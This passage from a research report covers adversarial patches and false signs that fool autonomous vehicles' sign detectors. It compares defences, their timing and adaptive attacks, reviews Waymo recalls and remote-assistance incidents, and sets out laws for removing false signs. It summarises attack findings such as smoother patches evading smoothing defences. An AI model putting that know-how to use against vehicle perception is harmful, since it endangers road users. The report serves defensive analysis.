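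The defence detected 95% of frames with large patches but 52% of those with small ones. It also needs to start with half a second of video without an effective patch. In the test with large patches, where half the videos contained an attack, about one alarm in six was false. On real roads, where patches are rare, nearly all alarms would be false.

Wu and colleagues' own defence uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each frame. Each detector scrambles the pixels differently, so a patch that fools one is less likely to fool all ten. One version runs all ten continuously. The other runs the ordinary detector until a tracked object suddenly vanishes for three frames, then runs the extra detectors one at a time until the object reappears.

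In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 m and 4 m away. Over the whole approach, the detector missed it in 2.5% of frames with the continuous version of the defence and 5.8% with the on-demand version. The defence worked less well with another camera in a vehicle security challenge, where the attack succeeded in 72% to 76% of frames without a defence, 22% to 31% with the continuous version and about 34% with the on-demand version.

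They also simulated stops at 20 to 40 km/h. Neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, and the on-demand version missed only a few at 40 km/h. These simulations are better evidence than accuracy on still images, but they went no faster than 40 km/h (25 mph), when a car has more time to spare than in the 35 mph example. The on-demand version also runs its extra detectors only when a sign it has already detected vanishes, so a patch that hides the sign from the start never triggers them.

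A vehicle can also compare images from its different cameras. *AD²* (2026) trains a model to judge whether images from three overlapping cameras, taken at two successive moments, are consistent. This should work best when something disturbs only one camera. A printed patch appears in every camera that faces it, so they may all produce the same wrong answer.

Lidar is more independent, although it can't read a sign's wording. It can detect a plate that the camera has missed, and it could also show that a supposed sign lacks the strong reflection of a real one.

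### Running times against the time budget

The table gives undefended results in brackets. Detection scores are mean average precision, except NutNet's, which is average precision for people. Wu and colleagues report the times for SAC and ObjectSeeker (a certified defence for detectors) as multiples of the undefended detector's time, and the table converts these to actual times. The undefended detector takes about 15 ms on their Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots.

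| Defence | Without a patch | With a patch | Time per image | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on patched stop signs, Wu and colleagues | Score 53.9 (56.2) | Attack succeeds in 15–19% of images (70–85%) | 15 ms, Jetson | 0.2 m |
| SAC masking, Wu and colleagues | Score 55.8 (56.2) | Attack succeeds in 70–85% (70–85%) | 84 ms, Jetson | 1.3 m |
| NutNet masking, Zheng and colleagues | In a supplement | Score 76.5 (30.7) | 71 ms | 1.1 m |
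| ObjectSeeker, Wu and colleagues | Score 55.7 (56.2) | Attack succeeds in 60–76% (70–85%) | 1.4 s, Jetson | 23 m |
| Certified masks on signs, Saxena and colleagues | 93.7% right (99.2%) | 85.7% right (76.6%), 60.0% guaranteed | None published | – |
| CertMask, Lyu and colleagues | 84.5% right (84.8%) | 75.5% guaranteed | None published | – |
| PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues | 82.5% right (83.7%) | 61.1% guaranteed | 0.48 s, RTX A4000 | 7 m |
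| Fastest PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues | 78.3% right (83.7%) | 44.2% guaranteed | 5 ms, RTX A4000 | 0.1 m |
| Comparison with earlier frames, Mu | Score 44 (46) | Score 36 (22) | 18 ms, or 50 ms under attack, T4 | 0.3 m, or 0.8 m |
| Ten detectors, continuous, Wu and colleagues | Score 54.1 (56.2) | Attack succeeds in 18–22% (70–85%) | 185 ms, Jetson | 2.9 m |
| Ten detectors, on demand, Wu and colleagues | No score on still images | Attack succeeds in 5.8% of outdoor frames | 15 ms, or 72 ms under attack, Jetson | 0.2 m, or 1.1 m |

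The rows come from tests with different images, attacks and computers, so they give only a rough ranking. For example, one simple smoothing defence took 832 ms per image in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and about 29 ms in Mu's, and it added only a tenth to the detector's time in Wu and colleagues' tests.

The delay also adds up because a tracker needs several detections. Four detections take 0.2 s at 20 frames a second but 0.74 s at 185 ms each, so running ten detectors continuously adds about half a second. That rules out comfortable braking in the 35 mph example but still allows hard braking. PatchCleanser would need 1.9 s, which leaves no margin even for hard braking. ObjectSeeker would need almost six seconds, by which time the car would have passed the sign.

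The on-demand version takes 0.15 s to detect that a sign has vanished and another 72 ms to recover it, which is slightly more than the comfortable margin. Adversarial training, the fastest PatchCURE and Mu's check on clean frames are all well within that margin. A vehicle that can read signs from several hundred metres would have time for even the slow methods, and a faster computer could classify many masked copies at once.

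Average times can hide slow frames. If one frame in ten takes 200 ms and the rest take 20 ms, the average is only 38 ms, but the slow frame may be the one with the patch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests sign recognition on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that slows down when it overheats, and therefore records temperature along with speed.

An attacker may also be able to slow the software down. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes a physical attack that overloads the tracker and delays perception by an average of 2.5 s, which is longer than the margin at 35 mph. A defence that runs extra computation whenever it detects a possible attack could add to this delay.

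### Attacks designed around the defence

A defence may look strong only because the attacker did not know about it. Researchers therefore also test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes the defence into account when computing the patch.

Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could easily get past SAC by computing a patch that fools both the detector and the patch finder. Smoothing defences detect sharp contrast, so a smoother patch can avoid them. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the success rate of one such patch rose from 37.5% without the defence to 41.4% with it.

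PAD and DIFFender resisted attacks better. DIFFender rebuilds parts of the image with a random process. PAD takes about 30 s per image and DIFFender about 12 s. Two other defences looked for features that most effective patches share, so changing a patch to avoid detection also weakened the attack. They took 0.4 s and 3.4 s per image, which is still slow for a moving car.

Wu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence except the random numbers drawn for each frame. The attacker's highest success rate against the continuous version was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary attack. The attack became weaker when the attacker also tried to make the ten detectors agree. These results are encouraging, but the designers of the defence ran the tests themselves, and another team might find a better attack.

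Certified defences guarantee a minimum accuracy against any patch within their stated limits, even if the attacker knows the defence. In Saxena and colleagues' test, the defended model was 85.7% accurate against patches designed to fool the undefended model. An attacker who knew the defence might push accuracy lower, but no single patch within the size limit could push it below 60.0%.

Several of these defences do not protect against appearing attacks. Wu and colleagues' method recovers real objects but does not check whether a detected object exists, and Mu's looks for objects that disappear. The certified guarantee for signs assumes a small patch on a real sign, but a false sign may fill the whole area the classifier examines.

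Ma and colleagues asked an image generator for stop signs without any text. Only 19% of people recognised the results as stop signs, but sign-recognition software still did so 82% of the time. A second model that looked for the word STOP might therefore reject some false signs, though probably only at short range, because the letters cover very few pixels at 50 m.

### When the camera and the map disagree

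Checking a detected sign against a stored map takes little computing, since the software only has to look up a position. *bAdvertisement* (2022) suggests extending this to a shared database of sign locations and contents that drivers' vehicles would update. The difficulty is deciding what to do when the detected sign and the stored data disagree.

A conflict between the map and the camera can look the same whether or not anyone has attacked the sign. If the camera doesn't detect a stop sign that is on the map, a patch may be hiding the sign, but the sign may also have fallen over, or the road authority may have removed it. If the camera detects a sign that isn't on the map, the sign may be false, new or temporary.

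*Trust, but Verify* (2022) introduced the first public collection of recorded drives in which the road had actually changed since the map was made. It contains more than 200 recordings. The paper describes recognising these changes as difficult even for people, who have to compare every nearby object with every nearby item on the map.

A vehicle could ignore any sign that isn't on its map. Suppose that out of every 1,000 unmapped stop signs a fleet detects, 999 are real temporary or new signs and one is false. The rule would prevent one needless stop but cause vehicles to run 999 real signs. These figures are invented, but patches would have to be very common before the rule made sense.

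The vehicle could instead obey whichever is stricter, its map or the signs it detects. A hidden stop sign would then cause no harm if the map contained it, and the vehicle would still obey temporary signs. However, it would sometimes stop needlessly where a sign had been removed. The rule also gives no protection against a false sign, because the false sign is always stricter than the map.

A shared database would shorten the period in which a new sign is missing from the map. But if several cars reported the same false sign, the database would appear to confirm it for every car behind them. Human staff could settle the conflict through remote assistance, but the first car may have to act before they answer.

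### From a warning to a safe action

Some defences only detect an attack. Mu points out that an earlier certified defence raises an alert and then depends on a human to intervene. Xiang and colleagues tested a version of PatchCURE that either gives an answer or raises an alarm. On clean photographs, it gave the right answer 64.7% of the time and otherwise gave a wrong answer or a false alarm. The version that always answers was right 78.3% of the time.

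A warning may also come too late for a driver. Suppose the same car is travelling at 35 mph and the alert comes 50 m before the stop line. If the driver needs 2.5 s to react, the car covers 39 m before braking begins and another 17 m under hard braking, so it stops about 6 m past the line.

An automated driving system can respond faster, but it has to choose a response. One candidate is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the stop or pull-over it makes when it can't continue safely. Whether that helps depends on how harmful needless braking would be. If p is the probability that a real stop sign applies, braking is the better choice when

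p > H_brake / (H_brake + H_miss)

where H_brake is the expected harm from braking for no reason and H_miss the expected harm from ignoring a real sign. If needless braking is a twentieth as harmful as ignoring a real sign, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 5%. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

When a car's map shows a stop sign at the junction ahead but its camera finds none, the car can begin comfortable braking at once and check for the sign while it slows. Needless braking does little harm here, because other drivers expect cars to slow down at junctions. If the car rules out a stop sign after half a second, it has lost only about 3 mph, whereas waiting half a second before braking would use up another 8 m of road.

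The manoeuvre should end at the stop line, as it would for a visible sign, because stopping a few metres further on could leave the car in the path of crossing traffic. If the map doesn't show the sign and the patch hides it throughout the approach, the car has no evidence that anything is wrong.

If an automated car travelling at 65 mph detects a false stop sign and brakes at 7 m/s², a car following two seconds behind has a gap of 58 m. If the second driver takes 2.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 73 m to avoid a collision. The false sign therefore causes a crash even though the automated car did what a stop sign requires.

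A minimal-risk manoeuvre that stops the car in its lane has the same effect. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is better, but not every fast road has one, and reaching it may mean changing lanes. On such roads, the cautious response to a suspected false sign is to keep moving with the traffic and perhaps slow down a little. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the car behind closes the gap by only about 16 m, assuming the same reaction time and hard braking by its driver. Gentle braking therefore leaves time for another check, although braking to a stop would still leave a stationary car on a fast road.

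The type of road helps to estimate p. A stop sign on the main carriageway of a motorway is so unlikely that a car could reasonably require further evidence, such as cones, a queue or a worker directing traffic. The choice is harder on a fast rural road, where roadworks may have a real temporary stop sign and the car may have little time to detect other evidence.

A false speed limit is a similar problem. Ma and colleagues' imitation of a 5 km/h sign fooled a detector in more than 96% of frames, both by day and by night. A car could limit the harm by easing off the accelerator instead of braking when a new limit is far below both the mapped limit and the speed of surrounding traffic. It would also need to delete any sign that later checks reject, because spatial memorisation could otherwise keep the false limit in force until the car had passed the sign.

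## What deployed fleets show about incidents and speed of repair

It is not known whether anyone has maliciously put an adversarial patch on a public road. Researchers made all the patches described so far. Waymo's filings on three recalls, which cover school buses, floodwater and freeway construction, describe faults in its own software. City officials' accounts of two traffic jams involving Waymo vehicles, in San Francisco and Austin, do not mention patches either. But none of these records comes from an inspection of road signs, so they provide little evidence about how often patches occur.

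The records are more useful on the speed of repair. They give the dates, and sometimes the times, when an operator noticed its vehicles making a mistake, kept them away from the danger, and corrected the software.

### Why a patch could go unrecorded

Crash reports can miss adversarial patches because a misread sign doesn't always cause a crash. If a car runs a patched stop sign at an empty junction, there may be nothing to report. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may brake in time and blame the car rather than the sign. Even after a collision, investigators may not think to examine the sign, especially if the stickers on it look like graffiti.

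Records of events without a collision have gaps. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, noted in an earlier decision that companies did not have to submit detailed information about vehicles stopping where they should not. It has since begun to collect figures on such stops, but Waymo (2026) maintained in a filing that the figures in its quarterly reports are confidential. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents by late April 2026, according to The Austin Chronicle. It lists only what people submit, and the city does not independently verify the reports. Public databases can also lag. The AI Incident Database's entry for an event in Austin on 1 March, *Incident 1543* (2026), dates from 18 June.

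A simple calculation shows how little an empty record can mean. Let q be the chance that somebody recognises an attack and publishes it, and let n be the number of attacks. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none is on record is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of being noticed and documented, the chance that fifty attacks would leave no record is about 61%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about one in 70,000. The absence of documented cases is therefore informative only if people usually notice patches, and nobody has measured how often they do.

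Operators are better placed to notice failures. Waymo found the earliest event in its school-bus recall through its own monitoring, even though the police had issued no citation. A company with a detailed map could look for places where one vehicle after another failed to detect a sign that is on its map. A published count of such places would be much better evidence than crash reports.

### Traffic cones in Denver

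The recent case most like a deliberate attack comes from Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on *Denver Post* reporting, describes a man who stops his car in front of a robotaxi, places orange cones around it and throws eggs at it. The robotaxi does not move because its software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter. In early December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police attribute about 30 incidents to him.

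Placing cones on the road resembles an appearing attack, because both are meant to make a vehicle respond to a restriction that does not exist. But the software correctly recognizes the cones, which are real, so they are closer to a counterfeit sign than to a patch. Any passer-by can also see what is going on. Someone has to be there each time to place the cones, whereas a patch keeps working after the attacker has left.

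None of the defences against patches would help, since there is no computed pattern to find or cover. Waymo also could not simply make its vehicles respond less to cones, because in May and again in November 2026 they entered closed freeway lanes marked with real cones.

The district attorney's office declined to press charges, saying there was no damage and therefore no crime. A Waymo representative said the incident cost the company about $2,000 in total. The decision may not be final, because in late November prosecutors were still collecting evidence of possible damage and planned to consult the city attorney about other ways to stop him. Their reasoning concerned damage to the vehicles, whereas a patch would alter only the sign or road.

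### How remote assistance works

A robotaxi that is stuck or cannot interpret a situation can request advice from a person. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explained that the vehicle starts the request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and that staff do not watch vehicles continuously. An agent sends back information or a suggested path, which the vehicle can reject. The vehicle remains in control throughout and usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

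Waymo gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds", including the agent's time to assess the situation and respond. Transmission takes up only a small part of this. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A signal and its reply therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 s, in which a car at 35 mph travels 5 to 8 m. If the whole exchange took five seconds, the car would travel 78 m, well past a stop sign it had first read from 50 m away. Waymo says it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions in real time.

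If the vehicle read the sign from much further away, an agent could answer in time and would probably recognise a stop sign with stickers on it in the camera image. But the vehicle won't request help with a hidden sign unless the map contains it, and it may obey a false sign that it accepts as real. A request is therefore most likely when the camera and the map conflict.

Remote agents also make mistakes. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses this case to challenge the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report compared seven companies and found average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds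 at May Mobility. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't tell how close remote assistance is to its capacity.

Remote assistance staff normally do not steer the vehicle. Tesla is an exception among the companies that replied to the senator, because its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped vehicle to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

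### When many vehicles ask at once

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This works as long as few vehicles need help at once. If an average request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes. The handling time and request rate are assumed, but the example shows how an answer that normally takes seconds can take minutes soon after demand exceeds capacity.

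On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited at junctions for a reply.

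The first lights failed at about noon, and Waymo reported no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and began parking vehicles or recalling them to depots. Operators can therefore take a whole fleet off the road, but Waymo decided to do so almost an hour after the surge began.

Accounts differ on how many vehicles stalled. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, said after a hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. Waymo's filing lists 829 vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so SFCTA appears to have counted stops as vehicles. Ordinary congestion caused some of those stops. Waymo says more than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. The remaining 4% or so matches the city's count of at least 63 vehicles that people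 had to retrieve.

The consequences were serious even on the lower count. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond, taking almost an hour in one case. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault. Waymo's account largely supports this view, since the vehicles could handle dark signals but had to wait for human confirmation.

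Stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each request separately.

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that vehicles there send fewer requests. An operator could treat a patch the same way, by marking a junction as unreliable after several vehicles report a conflict there. A single patch is unlikely to overwhelm the staff, because it affects only the vehicles that pass it, whereas the power failure affected junctions across the city. But the outage shows a risk of asking for help whenever a sign looks doubtful, because vehicles can block the road if they all stop to wait for an answer.

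### Hand signals in Austin

A robotaxi can obstruct a road even when every sign and signal is working. Early on 1 March 2026, while emergency crews were responding to a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance. According to ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, it blocked the road for more than a minute and the ambulance turned round. Waymo told CBS News that the vehicle had begun a U-turn to clear the way.

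Axios reported in *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) that a police officer scanned a code on the vehicle to contact Waymo's staff, switched off the automated driving and drove the vehicle into a parking garage. City officials said the blockage did not affect patient care.

Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymos lined up at a nearby junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police spent several minutes trying to wave the vehicles through as the traffic light cycled repeatedly, but the vehicles moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. The city expects companies to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. Officials said Waymo was slow to set up this exclusion zone and made it much smaller than they expected.

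The incident is relevant to a simple response to false signs, although it didn't involve any. If a police officer discovers a patched stop sign at a busy junction, the obvious immediate measure is to direct traffic until somebody removes the patch. That protects human drivers, but it protects robotaxis only if they follow the officer's gestures over their software's reading of the sign. An Austin police lieutenant told councillors that the vehicles were following traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions.

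Waymo has since worked on this weakness. On 19 November 2026 it filed two recalls, one of which concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. That recall followed a collision involving a vehicle that had been obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had already completed the update by 6 November.

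### From first event to full coverage

Companies usually fix recalled robotaxi software with an over-the-air update rather than a workshop visit. They report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These reports include a chronology, which makes them the best public evidence of how long repairs take.

Waymo gave its chronology of the school-bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An earlier update had caused the fault by changing how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. A vehicle that had stopped for a school bus could then determine that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction outside the normal release schedule. The correction took another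 18 days to reach the whole fleet because Waymo had to validate it and then released it in stages.

The freeway construction case, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is closer to a hiding attack. On 11 April 2026, a vehicle in Phoenix failed to recognise a ramp closure sign and drove past it into a construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day. A later software update improved recognition of construction zones and made vehicles slow down when they might be in one.

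The fastest response was to flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo changed its maps and weather limits the same day to keep the fleet away from roads at high risk of flooding. NHTSA said in its reply to the filing that all affected vehicles had these restrictions by 20 April and that Waymo still had to supply the final remedy.

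| Step | School buses | Freeway construction | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles affected | 3,067 | 3,871 | 3,791 |
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Interim restriction | None listed | April, then again on 19 May | 20 April |
| Software update begins | 5 November | 16 June | In development when Waymo filed |
| Whole fleet updated | 17 November | 29 June | – |
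| Decision to recall | 2 December | 8 June | 24 April |
| Report to NHTSA | 10 December | 2 July | 6 May |
| First event to full update | 56 days | 79 days | – |

Waymo could keep vehicles away from a danger within a day of recognising it, but a tested software change took weeks. Counting only from the seven events of 18 May, Waymo had restricted its vehicles after one day, updated the first of them after 29 days and updated them all after 42 days. The recall date shows little about the speed of repair. In the school-bus case, every vehicle had the new software two weeks before Waymo decided to call the update a recall.

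Restrictions are quick to impose because the operator only has to specify a location or conditions to avoid. Changing the software takes longer because engineers have to find the cause, fix it without breaking something else, and test the result. For a patch on a known sign, the operator could route vehicles around the junction or, if the sign is missing from the map, add it. Retraining the detector to resist similar patches elsewhere would be slower.

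The restriction still depends on somebody noticing the problem. In Phoenix, Waymo's committee first met nine days after the earliest event, and five more had occurred by then. Robotaxis in the same fleet run much the same software, so a patch that fools one may well fool others. If a hypothetical 50 of them pass a patched sign each day, a one-day response allows about 50 encounters and a 42-day response allows 2,100. The ratio between those totals depends only on the delay, not on the traffic figure. In both cases, the first vehicle passes the sign before anyone at the company can act.

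### Repairs that did not hold

Updating every vehicle in a fleet does not prove that a repair worked. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026, and by 29 June its whole fleet had the update to improve recognition of construction zones. From 1 October to 6 November, its vehicles had eight further incidents in closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company sent another update on 6 November, but within days three vehicles entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

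California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the vehicles off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

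The school-bus repair is also in doubt. Most of the known violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update, so NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether it had failed. Austin's school district had complained a year earlier that the updates were not working as intended, and had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, which would have needed no new software.

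If engineers struggle to correct errors involving ordinary cones and school buses, they may struggle more with adversarial patches, because an attacker can compute a new pattern after each update. A new pattern does not defeat a restriction at a known location, but the restriction protects only that location.

Waymo's timelines are also a favourable case because the company owns every affected vehicle, monitors the fleet and can update or restrict it without asking anyone. Private owners decide where their cars go, and some cars may never receive a correction, as the response to McAfee's altered speed limit sign suggests.

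## What the law lets road authorities remove, and how quickly

Removing a patch protects every vehicle that passes afterwards, including privately owned cars that never receive a software fix, and nobody has to work out first which models the patch fools. A road authority's power to remove an object depends on what it is and where it stands and, in some places, on whether it is dangerous and whether its owner has been notified.

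Lawmakers wrote most of these rules long before cars could read signs. California, for example, last changed its ban on unofficial signs in 1967. The rules can still apply to patches, but they fit some kinds much better than others.

### Objects and marks on the road

Under section 31 of South Australia's Road Traffic Act 1961, *Action to deal with false devices or hazards to traffic* (AustLII), the authority in charge of a road may remove and dispose of any false traffic control device on it, and anything else the authority is satisfied might be a hazard to traffic. The authority doesn't have to notify anyone, and the power applies despite any other law.

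The authority does not have to prove that a pattern has ever fooled a car, because the object only has to be a possible hazard. A false traffic control device is anything that "might be taken to be" an official one, and the definition does not specify whether a person or a machine has to make the mistake.

English law covers removal in several provisions. Section 132 of the *Highways Act 1980* is the most useful for patches. It applies to any picture, letter, sign or other mark painted on or fixed to the road surface, or to a tree, structure or works in the highway, without permission. The road authority may remove the mark without giving notice, establishing that the mark is dangerous or prosecuting anyone. A printed pattern is clearly a picture or mark, and a traffic sign is presumably a structure in the highway, so the section should cover both a sticker on a sign and paint on the carriageway.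 Dudley Council's *Illegal signs* cites section 132 as the basis for the council's policy of removing unauthorised signs and marks, though the council uses its judgement with shop displays and local fetes.

Section 149 of the *Highways Act 1980* covers objects left on the road. Under the wording in force in February 2020, the authority may remove an object at once if it has reasonable grounds for considering that the object is a danger to road users and that removal should not wait for a notice or a court order. If the object is only a nuisance, the authority must notify the person who left it and, if that person does nothing, apply to a magistrates' court. The authority may not know who left a patch, so a crew can act much sooner if there are reasonable grounds for treating the patch as a danger that cannot wait.

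A false sign on a post in the verge could fall under more than one section. The verge is part of the highway, as Lincolnshire County Council's *Objects placed on the highway* states, so the authority could treat the sign as an unauthorised sign under section 132 or as a dangerous deposit under section 149. It could also treat the post as a structure under section 143, but according to Local Government Lawyer it would first have to serve a notice on whoever controls the structure, so section 132 or 149 would be quicker.

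California's ban is wider. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21465* prohibits any unofficial sign, signal, device or marking on or in view of a highway, and any that imitates an official device, is meant to direct traffic or hides an official device from view. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21467* makes prohibited signs, signals, devices and lights public nuisances. The state transport department, local authorities and any California Highway Patrol member may remove them without giving notice or proving danger.

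Section 21465 bans unofficial markings, but section 21467, which grants the power to remove things without notice, does not list them, so that power does not clearly extend to a false lane line. A road authority can probably ignore this gap because it maintains the road surface. A highway patrol officer has no such role, so it would be legally safer for the officer to close the lane and call the authority.

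California has separate rules on encroachments, which are objects placed in the highway without authority. On county roads, the road commissioner may immediately remove an encroachment that is a traffic hazard, according to the 2010 text of Justia's *Streets and Highways Code Section 1480-1496*. The state highway rules, in the 2007 text of Justia's *California Code*, include a slower route. The department gives notice and can claim $350 for each day the encroachment remains beyond five days after the notice. If the owner disputes the notice, the matter may go to court. Using this route for a false sign would add days of delay that section 21467 does not require.

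The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national standard for signs, signals and markings. The current edition, FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023), took effect in January 2024, and states had two years to bring their own manuals into line. The *MUTCD* makes the public agency in charge of a road responsible for maintaining its signs and markings, and allows signs within the public strip of land along the road only with that agency's authority. Cleaning a sticker off a stop sign is therefore ordinary maintenance, and an agency hardly needs a special power to do it.

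### Private land and projected light

Most of these powers are slower or less certain when the object is off the road. In South Australia, the road authority can remove things without notice only if they are on the road. For an object on nearby land, the state's Minister must give the owner or occupier written notice, by post or in person, with a deadline for removing, altering or screening it. The Minister may take action and recover the cost only after the deadline has passed.

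The notice can cover anything that might reasonably be confused with an official device, make one harder to see, or "in any way constitute a hazard to traffic". The last ground is broad enough to include a patterned poster that looks nothing like a sign. Section 31 also expressly covers lights and sources of reflected light on nearby land.

England has a similar procedure with a narrower scope. Under section 69 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984*, the road authority may give the owner or occupier of land written notice to remove an object or device "for the guidance or direction of persons using the road". If they fail to do so, the authority may enter the land and remove it, causing as little damage as possible. The section sets no minimum notice period, so the authority could presumably choose a short one.

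A counterfeit speed limit sign in a front garden clearly fits the words "guidance or direction of persons". But a poster that people see as abstract art doesn't guide or direct anyone, even if it makes passing cars brake, so an English authority would have to persuade the owner to remove it or try other law, such as planning controls on advertisements.

California avoids this problem because its ban on unofficial signs covers any sign "in view of" a highway, whoever owns the land. Read literally, though, that would include shop signs. An official would have a much better case for removing the poster if it imitated a traffic sign or was meant to direct traffic. Going onto private property to remove it could also raise separate legal questions. The federal manual encourages states to stop outdoor advertising from resembling traffic control devices, but this too helps only if people can see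 the resemblance.

Projected light is even harder to remove legally, because the image isn't an object. In England, section 132 covers marks that someone paints, inscribes or fixes, and projecting light is none of these. The authority could treat a projector standing on the verge as a dangerous deposit, but not one in an upstairs window. Section 69 might apply to a projector that shows drivers a fake speed limit, but it is unlikely to cover an infrared pattern that drivers can't see.

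In California, a projected image of a sign is arguably an unofficial sign displayed in view of a highway. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2026) also bans any light that prevents a driver from readily recognising an official device, and officials may remove a prohibited light without notice. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) prohibits lights bright enough to impair drivers' vision, measured from the driver's position. The infrared attack by Zimmer and colleagues would escape both restrictions on lights if "driver" means a human, since a person looking at the sign would see nothing unusual.

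In the Israeli demonstration, a drone projected the speed limit. A flying drone is neither on the road nor on nearby land, so even South Australia's detailed rules on light do not clearly cover it.

### Police powers and emergency closures

Someone may find a patch when the road authority's office is closed. Lincolnshire tells residents to report immediate dangers outside office hours to the police, using their non-emergency number. The response may then depend on what an officer is allowed to do without the authority.

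According to *Abschleppen (allgemeine Erläuterungen)*, a chapter on towing in a German legal handbook, section 44(2) of Germany's road traffic regulations lets the police take provisional measures in place of the traffic authority when delay would be dangerous. Some lawyers think this rule allows the police to tow a badly parked car, but the chapter attributes that power to the states' general police laws. A similar disagreement could arise over whether the rule allows the police to take down a sign or only to direct traffic around it.

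The state laws can supply that power. *Police Law Baden Wuerttemberg* (Police Human Rights Resources, 2016) requires the police to take the necessary provisional measures when another body is responsible for dealing with a danger but cannot act in time, and to inform that body without delay. This is a duty, whereas the English, Californian and South Australian powers only permit removal. It also applies to any object, on public or private land, if there is a danger to public safety or order.

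In Austria, JUSLINE's *§ 44b StVO 1960* (1960) allows road maintenance bodies, fire services, the army and utility companies' emergency crews to regulate traffic when the matter cannot wait, either by giving instructions to road users or by putting up signals, signs or markings. A fire crew that noticed a false stop sign could therefore start regulating traffic without waiting for the police.

In England, section 67 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act allows police officers to put up official traffic signs in "extraordinary circumstances" to prevent danger, congestion or obstruction. Drivers must obey these signs, which can stay up for no more than seven days, or 28 if the reason is terrorism. The Act doesn't otherwise define extraordinary circumstances. A pattern that makes cars drive through a junction without stopping would seem to qualify, though a single scruffy sticker might not.

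Under section 14 of the same Act, the English road authority can also temporarily restrict or close a road, either by a formal order or, when the danger is urgent, by a notice. It may then put up whatever official signs it considers necessary. Closing the road would usually be excessive for a patch on a sign, because replacing the sign takes less time than organising a diversion. A closure is easier to justify when the pattern is on the surface of a fast road, because a crew has to occupy the lane to remove it anyway.

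### Five hard cases

The table shows how these rules apply to five kinds of patch or false sign. Where a rule's wording is ambiguous, the entry gives the more natural reading.

| Case | South Australia | England | California |
|---|---|---|---|
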